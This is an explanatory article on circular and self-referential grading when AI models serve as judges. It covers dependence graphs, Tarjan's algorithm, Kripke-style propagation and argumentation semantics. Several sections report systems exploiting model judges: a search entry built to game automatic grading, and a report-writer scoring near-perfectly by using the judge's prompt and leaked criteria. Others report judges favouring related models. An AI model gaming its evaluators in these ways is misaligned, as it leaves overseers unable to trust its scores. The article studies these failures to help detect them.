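# Circular and self-referential grading among AI models used as judges

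## What is a closed loop of model judges, and where do such loops arise?

An AI model acts as a judge when someone asks it to grade, compare or check the output of a model, possibly its own. Each result it returns is a verdict: a pass or fail, a score, or a preference between two outputs. Judges have become ordinary equipment in AI research. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, collected 14,171 papers from four conferences on language technology and looked closely at 3,334 on text generation. Before 2023 fewer than 1% of those papers used a model as a judge. In 2025 the share was 46%, ahead of human evaluation at 43%. Only 16% of the 2025 papers reported checking a judge against people. (The survey itself relied on language models to read the papers. On a hand-checked sample of 110, the models and the human readers agreed 95% of the time on whether a paper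 used a judge.)

The firmest source of credibility for a verdict is an anchor, which is a verdict from outside the network of judges. Anchors include human labels, answer keys and unit tests, which are short programs that run a piece of code and compare the result with the expected one. No judge in the network can alter an anchor, but the anchor may still be wrong. For example, the changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), part of a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones across the whole FrontierMath set.

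The dependence graph has one node per verdict and an arrow from verdict X to verdict Y wherever the evaluation pipeline (the automatic steps that turn raw outputs into reported grades) computes X from Y, weights X by Y or validates X against Y. Anchors have no arrows leading out of them. A closed loop, or dependence cycle, is a chain of arrows that leads from a verdict back to itself. It differs from a preference cycle in voting theory, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A preference cycle is an inconsistency in a ranking, and it can occur in a pipeline whose dependence graph has no loop.

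### Grading each other is not enough

Suppose model A gives B's essay 8 out of 10, and B gives A's essay 5. The models grade each other, but neither score depends on the other, so the graph of verdicts has two nodes and no arrows. If B had given A a 9, A's score for B would still be 8.

Now let the pipeline give a grade more weight the better the grader's own essay did. A's final mark depends on how much B's grade counts, and so on B's final mark. B's final mark depends in the same way on A's. That is a loop, and it came from the weighting rule; the essays and the raw grades are the same as before. (If the rule covered B's grade alone, the graph would have an arrow and still no loop.)

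Models can grade one another without forming a closed loop. In *Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026), twelve models wrote 420 questions, answered all of them and graded one another's answers, producing 55,440 grades for the main ranking. A diagram of who grades whom would have 132 arrows and many cycles, but each model's score is the plain average of the grades from the other eleven. Self-grades are excluded, and a judge's own score does not affect how much its grades count, so no verdict depends on another. On questions with answer keys, the same procedure produced peer scores that correlated closely with accuracy (0.90 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and 0.87 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems).

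Grades can be wrong even without a loop. Averaging the judges' scores does not remove a bias they share. In the same experiment, the model whose answers always came first on the page scored 0.39 points higher, on a ten-point scale, than it did when the order was random.

### Where loops arise in practice

Peer scoring becomes circular when the judgments of higher-scoring models get more weight. In *EigenBench*, Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) rank models by how well their behaviour fits a written set of values. Each model's score is the sum of its peers' approval, weighted by the peers' own scores. They grant that this "may appear circular" but defend the weights on the premise that a model that fits the values better is also a better judge of the fit. They think this premise is likely to hold for kindness and less likely to hold for plainspokenness.

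Loops also arise, less conspicuously, when teams validate their judges. A team may check a judge's reliability by comparing its labels with those of a second judge. This creates a loop if the only reason to trust the second judge is its agreement with the first. *DeflectBench* (2026), a test of how language models produce rhetorical fallacies, is in this position. Two judge models from different companies scored nearly 24,000 responses on eight yes-or-no questions, and the published reliability figures compare the two judges with each other. *DeflectBench* states that agreement bounds the judges' consistency "but not their correctness", and treats the finer-grained rates as provisional until people have checked them.

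Other papers draw stronger conclusions from agreement between judges. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three judges agreed on 89.4% of verdicts about whether an answer was correct and 92.3% of verdicts about whether a model had declined to answer, and takes this as confirmation that the evaluation is reliable. The evaluation has some outside support, because its judging prompts came from earlier work that had compared them with human labels. For the verdicts on declining to answer, however, that comparison ran the prompt on a different model.

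Opening such a loop can take relatively little human labelling. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed language models for finance, also began with a second judge, Claude, which re-graded 3,000 responses and agreed with the first judge, DeepSeek, on 91.6%. One of the study's authors then labelled 504 cases without seeing either verdict, including all 252 on which the judges had split. After weighting, the human agreed with DeepSeek on 91.4% of verdicts and with Claude on 90.0%. DeepSeek tended to reject answers that the human accepted, while Claude tended to accept answers that the human rejected, which could not have been learned by comparing the two judges alone. A single annotator with a stake in the study provides a weak check, but it still comes from outside the two models.

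In the shortest possible loop, a pipeline validates a judge's verdict against that same verdict. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment*, simulated this with search systems from the 2024 round of TREC, an evaluation exercise run by the US standards agency NIST. They let the systems reorder their results using relevance labels from a model judge called Umbrela, then scored the systems with the same labels. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 on a ranking measure where 1 is perfect, but the same twelve scored between 0.68 and 0.72 under human labels.

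The simulation is an extreme case because the systems had the judge's exact labels. In *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, Dietz still expects milder versions to spread, because a judge inside a search system often improves the results by human standards too. But the evidence that judges agree with people comes from older systems that had no judge inside. It does not apply to systems that developers have since built around the judge, so Dietz wants fresh human labels in every round of evaluation.

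Something similar can happen when models check the test itself. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, asked three models to check the labels of grammar tests in which one of two near-identical sentences is supposed to be the acceptable one. On the English test, when the models had to choose a sentence, they agreed with the human majority on 94 to 95% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. Yet they caught only 9 to 20% of the pairs whose label people reject, while a single person caught 47%. There were just 19 such pairs, so those percentages are rough. The evidence for an effect on scores is stronger. Across the English test and a much larger one in Quebec French, deleting the pairs that a model validator flagged raised the accuracy of ten other models by 5.6 points more than deleting pairs at random. The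 validators were not among the ten models tested, so this was not strictly a closed loop. The loop would close if a developer used a model to vet a test and then used that model's score on the test as evidence that it is a good validator.

Training is the third setting. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, on tasks where success is hard to verify, the model in training also serves as its own reward model, the component that scores outputs so that training can favour the better ones. It reports that this required "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". *AudioRSI* (2026), which trains a model to reason about sound, likewise has a copy of the model compare the model's lines of reasoning, but it keeps a separate reward for the correct final answer, which serves as an anchor.

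Each grade comes from a version of the model that earlier grades shaped, so a graph with a node for every grade at every training step would contain no loop. The loop appears when someone cites the fact that training rewarded the model for grading well as evidence that the finished model does grade well. Kush Varshney of IBM, whom Brodsky quotes in *Who watches the AI watchers?*, compares the risk to holding a microphone close to a speaker, because a feedback system amplifies whatever errors enter it.

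### Three judges and their reports

A network of three judges is enough to show the difficulty, though real pipelines have thousands of verdicts. Judges A, B and C write reports on one another's reliability. A rates B's report as sound, B rates C's as unsound, and C rates A's as unsound and B's as sound. A report counts as sound exactly when all its claims are true. Which of the three reports are sound?

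The graph has a node for the verdict on each report and four arrows: A to B, B to C, C to A, and C to B. It contains two loops, a long one through all three reports and a short one between B and C. A new reader could check an essay's facts and arguments without knowing its grade, but these reports are only about each other, so the reader would have nothing outside the reports to check.

Small changes to the network make it a different problem:

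- A and B vouch for each other, and C is absent. This is the position of two judges whose only credential is their mutual agreement.
- A vouches for B, while B rejects A.
- All three original reports stand, and a unit test shows C's report to be unsound.

### Judges of judges

One could ask a fourth judge, D, which of the three reports are sound. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) surveys this practice. A meta-judge receives the original prompt, the model's answer and the first judge's evaluation, then validates, corrects or criticises that evaluation. D may well be better at this than A, B or C, but its report is another verdict with its own node in the graph, and anyone who wanted a reason to believe the first three will want a reason to believe D. A fifth judge could check D, and so on. In *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*,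 Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) calls these "infinite monitoring chains" and considers them inevitable wherever nobody knows the right answers and nobody wants to take the experts on trust.

No actual pipeline contains an infinite chain of judges. Some chains end at an anchor, and some end at a judge that the builders trust without a further check, often because it is the strongest model they can afford. The rest form loops, because the number of models is finite and a chain that never stops must return to a model it has already passed. Adding D therefore raises the question of whether D is reliable, and whether that question can be answered depends on what D's verdict is based on.

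Silva and colleagues collect two results that illustrate the difference. One team's panel of meta-judges improved precision by more than 15% on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs for which the correct choice is known, so the result is a finding about correctness. In another project, a single model took turns as author, judge and meta-judge during training, and its win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. That improvement may be real, but the evidence for it comes from another model judge, because AlpacaEval 2 uses a GPT-4 model to pick the winners.

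*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that when the evaluator and the generator are the same kind of thing, the justification is circular, and neither a better model nor a calibrated evaluator can remove the circularity. This seems right about better models, since a stronger D still has to be validated. But it goes too far about calibration if that includes calibration against human labels. The 504 hand labels in the finance study showed which way each judge erred, and that information came from outside both models.

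Most builders know about the regress and go ahead anyway. The most obvious reason is that human grading is slow. If a person took one minute over each of the 55,440 grades in the experiment by Margalit and colleagues, the job would take 924 hours, or about 23 working weeks; the models finished in 3.9 hours. Even well-resourced evaluations use model judges. The organisers of a 2025 TREC track on choosing the right model for a question had planned to have NIST assessors label the models' answers. According to the *Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models track* (2026), NIST instead supplied reference answers to 37 of the 50 questions, and GPT-5 compared all the models' responses with them. The grading still relies on a source outside GPT-5, which only has to match each response to an answer it did not write. *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?* recommends a similar division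 of labour, in which domain experts decide which pieces of information a good answer must contain and the model does the tedious matching.

Grading against a reference answer works only where some person can write that answer. Corrada-Emmanuel distinguishes two motives for using model judges. One is economic, and a team with enough money could replace those judges with people. The other is ignorance, which applies when the models are doing work that their supervisors cannot follow. In that case, hiring more people does not produce an answer key, and the judges' verdicts on one another may be most of the evidence there is.

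## How can the loops in an evaluation pipeline be found?

When most of the evidence consists of judges' verdicts on one another, a team needs to know which verdicts depend on which. Someone has to list every arrow in the dependence graph, and then a short program can find every loop, using a fast algorithm known since 1972. Making the list is the hard part because some arrows don't appear in any configuration file, and the program will miss any loop that includes an unlisted arrow.

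### Listing the arrows

An arrow runs from a verdict to whatever it depends on. A useful test for each pair of verdicts is whether this one could have changed if that one had come out differently. Arrows turn up in five places:

- Another verdict enters the calculation, as when a final mark averages several grades or a meta-judge reads a first judge's evaluation.
- A weight based on other verdicts decides how much a judge's grades count.
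- A set of labels validates the judge, and another model wrote the labels.
- A model that the pipeline also judges wrote the rubric, the example answers or the test questions. None of these is a verdict on an output, but each helps to fix what will count as good, so each should get its own node.
- A judge's labels or answers served as training data for the model under test.

A judge's rank can rise a lot when it writes the test material. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ranked 21 judges on pairs of conversations in which one conversation contained a planted flaw. A judge had to pick the better conversation, locate the flaw and name its type. GPT-5.5 wrote the conversations and came second. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third, while the other 19 judges kept almost the same order. Both models did better on their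 own conversations, though the exact ranks are rough because the second set had only 107 usable pairs and no human audit. This is an arrow without a loop, because GPT-5.5's score depends on the conversations but does not affect them. It would become a loop if the highest-ranked judge were chosen to write the next edition's conversations.

Loops that run through training data take more work to trace. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), which compares human and machine-made training data, the model Qwen-3-32B picked the better of two candidate replies in more than 200,000 synthetic conversations, and gpt-oss-20b, a model from another company, graded the results. Using a separate grader removes the most direct loop. The study then checked gpt-oss-20b against two people on 50 comparisons per task, and against a newer Qwen model on thousands. Because the newer Qwen model comes from the same line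 as the one that labelled the training data, its agreement is weaker evidence than the number of comparisons suggests. The human check avoids this problem, but its sample is small.

A graph with one node per verdict can have tens of thousands of nodes, so a team may prefer to merge them, for instance into one node for all of A's grades and one for all of B's. Any loop in the full graph will still appear in the merged graph, as long as each arrow inside a merged node is kept as an arrow from that node to itself. However, merging can create false loops. If one of A's grades depends on one of B's, and a different grade of B's depends on a different one of A's, the merged graph has a loop but the full graph may not. A merged graph without loops therefore shows that the full graph has none, while a loop in the merged graph is a reason to draw that part in full.

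### Finding the groups

Listing every loop is usually impractical. If a pipeline weighted the scores of twelve models by one another, so that each score depended on the other eleven, the graph would have 119,481,284 loops. All of them would lie in one strongly connected component, which is a largest possible group of verdicts that can all reach one another by following arrows. Each verdict belongs to exactly one component, and no loop crosses between components. A component of two or more verdicts always contains a loop, but a component of one contains a loop only if the verdict has an arrow to itself, which the program has to check separately.

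Tarjan (1972), in *Depth-First Search and Linear Graph Algorithms*, gave a method that finds all the components in a single pass. It keeps a stack, a pile that gives up only its top item, and works like this:

1. Take any unvisited verdict, give it the next free number and put it on the stack. Its "low value" starts out equal to its number.
2. Follow its arrows one at a time. If an arrow leads to an unvisited verdict, explore that verdict fully before going on, then copy its low value if that is smaller. If the arrow leads to a verdict already on the stack, copy that verdict's number if it is smaller. If the arrow leads to a verdict that has left the stack, ignore it.
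3. When no arrows remain, compare the verdict's low value with its number. If they are equal, take everything off the stack down to and including this verdict. Those verdicts form one component. If the low value is smaller, leave the verdict where it is, because it belongs with something further down the pile.

An example pipeline has six verdicts. Verdict u is the result of a unit test. Verdict a is a judge's verdict on the same program, and the pipeline corrects it using u. Verdicts b, c and d are the reliability ratings of three judges. The pipeline computes b from a and c, c from d, and d from b. Verdict e is an essay grade weighted by d. The arrows are therefore a to u, b to a, b to c, c to d, d to b, and e to d.

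Suppose the search begins at e and goes to d, b, a and then u, numbering them 1 to 5. The unit test, u, has no outgoing arrows, so it comes off the stack at once, followed by a. The search returns to b and follows the remaining arrow to c, which it numbers 6. An arrow from c leads back to d.

| Verdict, in order of completion | Number | Final low value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 5 | 5 | leaves the stack alone |
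| a | 4 | 4 | leaves the stack alone |
| c | 6 | 2 | stays, because it reaches d |
| b | 3 | 2 | stays, because it reaches d through c |
| d | 2 | 2 | leaves the stack together with b and c |
| e | 1 | 1 | leaves the stack alone |

The components are u, a, the group b-c-d, and e. The method visits each verdict once and follows each arrow once, so, as Tarjan shows, its running time is linear in the number of verdicts and arrows. Tarjan and Zwick (2022), in *Finding Strong Components Using Depth-First Search*, describe two other linear-time methods, so the choice of algorithm matters little here.

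Each component also comes out after the components it depends on, so the pipeline can run the unit test, compute a, handle b, c and d together, and then compute e. It can't compute b, c and d one after another, because each depends on another of the three.

Nothing depends on e, so e is not in a loop. But e depends on d, so if the pipeline cannot settle d, it cannot settle e either. Flagging only the verdicts inside loops would therefore miss the problem with the essay grade. In a real pipeline, the verdicts that depend on a loop from outside may well outnumber those inside it, since thousands of grades can depend on one weight. Verdict a is unaffected because it does not depend on the group.

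The group is connected to the unit test through a, but the loop remains because b still depends on c. Replacing any one of b, c and d with an anchor would break the loop. In a larger component, choosing which verdicts to anchor takes more thought.

### Arrows that no configuration file shows

Human labels may not be anchors if a model proposed each one and a person only approved it. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, warns that this way of working leads people to agree blindly with the model even when it is wrong. The catalogue *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) lists the same problem among the ways evaluations that use LLM judges fail. A label made this way needs an arrow to the model's proposal. The arrow isn't needed if people label before they see any model's verdict, as the annotator in the finance study did.

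Shared origins can also create hidden dependencies, even when the teams behind the system and the evaluation don't know about each other. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), which generates question-and-answer pairs for grading reports, notes that circularity can arise by accident when a system and its evaluation use the same underlying model or a similar prompt.

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured one such case, in which the judge is related to the model that wrote the training data. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, separately on each set of answers, producing three students from each smaller model. Finally, the three large models judged the students in pairs on two benchmarks, Arena-Hard (500 questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 questions).

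The leakage score measures how much two judges favor their own students. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% against Gemini's student, while Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40%. The average of the two figures is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% higher than that. The score is the mean of this percentage and the matching one for Gemini and its own student.

| Judges compared | Mistral students | Qwen students |
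|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that leakage is widespread, but every large figure in the table involves Gemini, so the results are also consistent with a narrower effect specific to that model. The near-zero scores are hard to interpret because the measure detects only disagreement between two judges. If GPT-4o and Llama shared a bias, each could overrate both student models and the score would stay at zero.

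A smaller test with human labels helps find these loops. When GPT-4 judged pairs that included an answer from a related model, such as Vicuna, it wrongly preferred the related model's answer 17.8 percentage points more often than the other answer. Correcting the scores with a held-out set reduced the gap to 7.3 points.

Leakage was higher when the judge was more closely related to the teacher. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, it was 23.6% when the teacher and the judge were the same model, 8.9% when the judge was a different model from the same series, and 2.8% when the judge came from an older series. The form of the training data also mattered, with leakage of 5.2% when the large models supplied only preferences between pairs of responses and people had written the example answers. That is mildly reassuring for pipelines that use a judge only to label data.

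Asking the judges does not reveal these arrows, because the judges recognised their own students' answers between 30% and 53% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. A small text classifier trained for the purpose told the three students apart with 82.4% accuracy. Much of the signal seems to come from style, since rewriting the answers in a neutral style in a later run cut the leakage between GPT and Gemini judges from 17.5% to 9.0%.

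When one model is both teacher and judge, the student's score depends on that model twice. Strictly, this is a shared origin and not a loop, because nothing about the model depends on the student's score. It becomes a loop when a team keeps using the model to generate training data because its students score well, which is a natural choice.

### Search systems with a judge inside

Search evaluation has the best-documented cases, because it has human labels to compare with. In *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, Dietz lists the ways a search system can use a judge. The judge can reorder results, supply one of several ranking signals, filter or label training data, or help simulate users. An evaluator who sees only the system's output may not know about any of these uses.

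*LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* reports a simulation in which systems reordered their results using the same labels later used to grade them. The reordering made the judge's ranking of the systems agree less with the human one. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two rankings from 1 (same order) to −1 (reverse order), fell from 0.84 to 0.63 for the top 60 systems. Among the top five it was −0.40, meaning the judge and the human assessors disagreed on seven of the ten possible pairs. The loop doesn't account for all of this disagreement. Among the top 20, tau was only 0.51 before any reordering and 0.44 after it, and people had labelled just 27 queries.

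A real entry to the same competition suggests that a system can rank well under a model judge without having the judge's exact labels. A team that included Clarke built the entry to exploit automatic grading. They pooled results from 15 preliminary runs and had GPT-4o rank them, using prompts from other work. The entry came fifth under the model judge and 28th under human assessors.

Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, looked for the same effect without any attempt to exploit the judge. They compared search systems built on language models with an "oracle" that sorts the retrieved passages by their human labels. On queries from 2019, the oracle scored 0.892 under human labels and the best model-based system scored 0.747, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Under a Gemini judge the order reversed, with the oracle at 0.864 and the system at 0.947. The comparison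 under human labels is itself slightly circular, because the same labels built the oracle and scored it, so it could hardly lose. Even so, the model-based systems' rankings matched the judge's assessments far better than people's.

Balog and colleagues had one Gemini model rewrite the passages and another judge them, and the scores did not change significantly, so bias toward machine-written text was apparently not the cause. Ranking passages and judging their relevance are nearly the same task, and a ranking model and a judging model may make the same mistakes.

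Human-written grading criteria are a better defence, but only while they stay secret. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) built a report-writing system called Crucible and tested it on 19 requests. For each request, assessors had listed the facts that a good report should contain, without help from a model. A model judge then checked the reports against the list. When Crucible filtered its sentences with the judge's own prompt for checking citations, its citation score rose by 18 to 20%. When it also had the list of facts, it reached 0.97 to 0.99 on every measure. This is an extreme case, because a real system would guess only part of the list. However, Crucible guessed some of the facts unaided, and Dietz and colleagues expect a system's guesses to overlap more with the list where a model drafts it and people only filter it.

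They also used the filter in live competitions in 2025. On one task with automatic grading, it raised citation support from 0.83 to 0.99, and Crucible's variants became almost impossible to tell apart. On another task, where people checked the citations, the approaches scored from 0.59 to 0.80. The tasks differ, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests a practical test for hidden arrows. A team can put the judge inside a system, then have both the judge and people grade the output. If the judge's score rises much more than the human score, the judge is unsafe for grading any system that might contain something like it.

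### Do time stamps remove a loop?

Developers often have one version of a model grade the next, so version 1 grades version 2 and version 2 grades version 3. If the team trusts version 2 as a grader because version 1 graded it well, the grade for version 3 depends on the grade for version 2. As with grades from successive training steps, every arrow points to an earlier verdict, so Tarjan's algorithm will report each verdict separately and find no loops. If the graph instead had a single node for the model's grade across all versions, that node would have an arrow to itself.

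Time stamps therefore remove the loop, but they do not add the human check it lacked. The chain of grades traces back to version 1's grade for version 2. Unless people had tested version 1 as a grader, everything later in the chain rests on version 1's untested preferences.

Suppose version 1 overrates long answers. It gives high marks to a long-winded version 2, which learns from those marks and passes an even more long-winded version 3. The grades would look the same if each version had really improved. Version 3 may be better, perhaps because it trained on more text, but these grades are not evidence of that, and grades from later versions would have the same weakness.

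A preference also doesn't necessarily fade as it passes down the chain. In one experiment by Li and colleagues, the model that wrote the training data had itself learned from the judge's answers, so the judge influenced the final student indirectly. Leakage was between 19.3% and 22.3%, compared with 23.6% when the influence was direct. This result covers only one extra step with one pair of judges, too little to extrapolate to ten versions, but it gives no sign that adding steps removes the problem.

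A chain of versions can also gain an anchor later. If people check a sample of version 3's verdicts, the grades version 3 gives have outside support from then on. Earlier grades gain none until someone checks them or has version 3 grade the same outputs again. This support weakens as later versions produce outputs unlike the ones people checked, so the chain needs repeated human checks, as search evaluation does.

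An audit therefore needs another pass besides the search for components. This pass starts at the anchors, follows the arrows backwards and marks every verdict it reaches, which also takes linear time. A verdict without a mark has no outside support, whether or not it lies in a loop. A mark is necessary for a verdict to be settled by outside evidence, but it is not always sufficient. In the example with six verdicts, b, c and d are all marked through the unit test, yet they still depend on one another. Whether the test result is enough to settle them depends on the rule that combines a and c into b.

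## When can verdicts that depend on each other be settled?

Suppose that c copies d, d copies b, and b passes if a or c passes. If the unit test settles a as a pass, then b passes whatever c turns out to be, so d passes, and then c does too. The loop is still in the graph, but it no longer prevents these verdicts from being settled. Now suppose instead that b passes only if a and c both pass. If a passes, b still depends on c, c on d, and d on b, so none of those three can be settled. But if a fails, b fails at once.

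This reasoning uses propagation, which settles verdicts in rounds and relies only on verdicts already settled. The method comes from the philosophy of language. In *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, Kripke (1975) wanted to explain how a language can contain statements about the truth of its own statements when some of them, such as "this sentence is false", lead to contradiction. He imagined teaching someone the word "true". The learner already asserts that snow is white, so they learn to call "snow is white" true. If a newspaper prints that sentence, the learner can agree that the newspaper has printed something true, and then that this remark is true as well. Most sentences about truth eventually get a value this way. Kripke calls them grounded and the rest ungrounded, and the same distinction applies to pass-or-fail verdicts.

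### How propagation works

1. Give each anchor its value and mark every other verdict unknown.
2. Work out each verdict again from its rule, using the values from the round before.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round changes nothing.

Step 2 needs a way to calculate with unknowns. Kripke used the strong Kleene rules, named after the logician Stephen Kleene:

| X | Y | X and Y | X or Y |
|---|---|---|---|
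| pass | pass | pass | pass |
| pass | unknown | unknown | pass |
| pass | fail | fail | pass |
| unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| unknown | fail | fail | unknown |
| fail | fail | fail | fail |

"Not" swaps pass and fail and leaves unknown unchanged. An "and" fails if any of its inputs fails, and an "or" passes if any of its inputs passes, even if the other inputs are unknown. A majority vote can also be settled early, as when three passes in a panel of five decide the vote before the other two verdicts are in.

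Under these rules, "X passes or X does not pass" stays unknown as long as X's verdict is unknown, although ordinary logic makes it true whatever the verdict is. Kripke also discusses rules that count it as true from the start. His construction works with any set of rules under which filling in an unknown never changes a result that is already settled.

Because of that condition, propagation never takes back a verdict it has settled. Each round settles at least one more verdict until a round changes nothing, so a pipeline with 1,000 verdicts needs at most 1,001 rounds. The result is what Kripke calls the smallest fixed point. It is a fixed point because applying the rules again doesn't change it, and it is the smallest because every other fixed point agrees with it on everything it settles. A grounded verdict therefore has the same value in every consistent assignment, if there are any.

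Propagation also limits the effect of a contradiction. If two verdicts in a pipeline of 1,000 contradict each other, no assignment satisfies all the rules, and a program that searched for one would settle none of the other 998. Propagation leaves the two verdicts unknown, along with any that depend on them, and settles whatever else it can.

All this fails if a rule treats "unknown" as information. Suppose that A copies B, and that B passes unless A has already passed. In round 1 A is unknown, so B passes. A then passes because B did, B loses its pass because A has one, and the two keep changing forever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth* (1995) reports that the philosophers Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap use a "not" of this kind, which turns unknown into true, as an argument against theories like Kripke's. In a pipeline the problem is easy to create by accident,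 with a rule such as "if the reviewer returns nothing, let the answer through". Applying such defaults only after propagation has finished avoids it.

### One solution, two or none

The reports of judges A, B and C, each of which is only about the others' reports, translate into three rules:

- A's report is sound exactly when B's is sound.
- B's report is sound exactly when C's is unsound.
- C's report is sound exactly when A's is unsound and B's is sound.

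The example comes from *Phantom Paradoxes* (Bae, 2026), an experiment on whether language models can solve such puzzles. Propagation makes no progress on it, because every verdict starts as unknown and each rule then returns unknown in every round. The same happens in any loop that doesn't depend on an anchor, because the strong Kleene rules never turn unknowns alone into a pass or a fail.

Trying out the possibilities gets further. The first rule gives A and B the same value. If both their reports are unsound, C's is unsound too, because C vouches for B. But B's report says exactly that C's is unsound, which would make B's sound, a contradiction. If A's and B's reports are both sound, C's is unsound because C rejects A, and this fits B's report. So only one of the eight possible assignments works, with A and B sound and C unsound.

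Two judges are enough to produce the other kinds of loop. If A and B vouch for each other, there are two consistent assignments, one with both reports sound and one with both unsound. If A vouches for B but B rejects A, no assignment is consistent. If A's report is sound, then B's is also sound, which makes A's unsound. If A's report is unsound, then B's is also unsound, so B is wrong to reject A and A's report is sound.

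These two networks have the same dependence graph, with one arrow from A to B and one from B to A. Tarjan's algorithm will find the loop in each but cannot distinguish them, because the networks differ in the content of their reports.

A simple ring, in which each judge reports only on the next, never has exactly one solution. It has two if the number of rejections is even and none if it is odd. If we assume that the first report is sound, each vouch around the ring passes that value on and each rejection reverses it. After an even number of reversals, the value returns to the first report unchanged. The same happens if we assume that the first report is unsound, so both assumptions give a solution. After an odd number, the value comes back reversed and contradicts whichever assumption we started with.

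The three-report loop has exactly one solution because C's report makes two claims, which join two rings together. If C only rejected A, the ring through all three would contain two rejections and have two solutions. If C only vouched for B, the ring between B and C would contain one rejection and have no solution. This makes the single solution fragile, since the loop would no longer have exactly one if C left out either claim on a second run.

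A single anchor removes the difficulty. Suppose a unit test shows that C's report is unsound, which gives it a value before round 1. Round 1 then settles B's report as sound, because its only claim is that C's report is unsound, and round 2 settles A's report as sound. These values are the same as before, but they now follow from a test result.

### Nixon and Dean

Kripke's best-known example comes from the Watergate scandal. John Dean, President Nixon's former lawyer, says that everything Nixon says about Watergate is false. Nixon says that everything Dean says about Watergate is false. Each statement covers the other, so the two form a loop with two rejections.

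Dean and Nixon each claim that everything the other says about Watergate is false. In practice they have also said other things about Watergate, and those can settle whether each accusation is true. If any of Dean's other statements is true, Nixon's accusation is false, and we can tell this without assessing Dean's accusation. Dean's accusation is then true if all of Nixon's other statements are false, and false if any of them is true. If Nixon has made another true statement and Dean has not, Dean's accusation is false and Nixon's is true. If neither has made another true statement, one accusation is true and the other false, but nothing determines which.

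A slightly different pair of statements can lead to a contradiction. Jones's only statement about Watergate is that most of Nixon's statements about it are false. Nixon says that everything Jones says about Watergate is true. If Nixon's other statements about Watergate are evenly divided between true and false, this endorsement determines whether most of his statements are false. If the endorsement is true, most of them are not false, so Jones is wrong and the endorsement is false. If it is false, most of them are false, so Jones is right and the endorsement is true. One more true statement by Nixon would remove the paradox, because Jones would then be wrong either way.

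Kripke concludes that problematic sentences cannot be identified in advance from their wording alone. Jones's remark is ordinary, and whether it is paradoxical depends on what Nixon happens to have said. Pipelines have the same problem. In the pipeline where b passes if a or c does, the loop causes no trouble when the program passes its unit test. When the program fails, b depends on c alone, and the loop has two solutions. A team that approves the design after checking only a passing result will miss this, so it has to run propagation again on each new set of results.

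### Arguments that attack one another

The same construction appeared twenty years later in artificial intelligence, in work on how programs should handle conflicting arguments. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, reduced a dispute to a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which, ignoring their content. A set of arguments defends an argument if it attacks every one of that argument's attackers. The construction starts with the empty set, which defends only the arguments that have no attackers. It adds those, then adds whatever the larger set defends, and continues until there is nothing to add. The result is the grounded extension, the least fixed point of the function that maps each set to the arguments it defends.

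*Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, by Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, describes the same procedure with labels. An argument is "in" if all its attackers are "out", "out" if at least one attacker is "in", and "undecided" otherwise. This amounts to propagation with a single rule for every node: an argument stands exactly when none of its attackers does.

Dung's opening example has two speakers whose countries are at war. The first says that negotiation is impossible because the second speaker's government does not recognise the first's. The second replies that the first speaker's government doesn't recognise theirs either. These two arguments attack each other. Then the first speaker adds, "But your government is a terrorist government." This third argument attacks the reply. Nothing attacks the third argument, so it is accepted, the reply is rejected, and the original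 complaint is accepted. The third argument settles the loop from outside, much as the unit test settled B and A.

Unlike a unit test, which provides evidence, the accusation of terrorism is accepted only because nobody has answered it. Dung says the theory is meant to capture the principle that whoever has the last word wins. If a pipeline applies this method to judges' criticisms of one another, it will treat any criticism that no other judge has disputed as established. That may be reasonable if people have checked the undisputed criticisms, but otherwise the method favors whichever judge spoke last.

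An attack works like a rejection, so the counting rule for rings applies here too. If two arguments attack each other, either one can be in and the other out. Dung's example is again about Nixon, who was a Republican and so presumably not a pacifist, but also a Quaker and so presumably a pacifist. The grounded extension contains neither argument. If three arguments form a ring in which each attacks the next, there is no consistent way to mark every argument in or out, and all three stay undecided.

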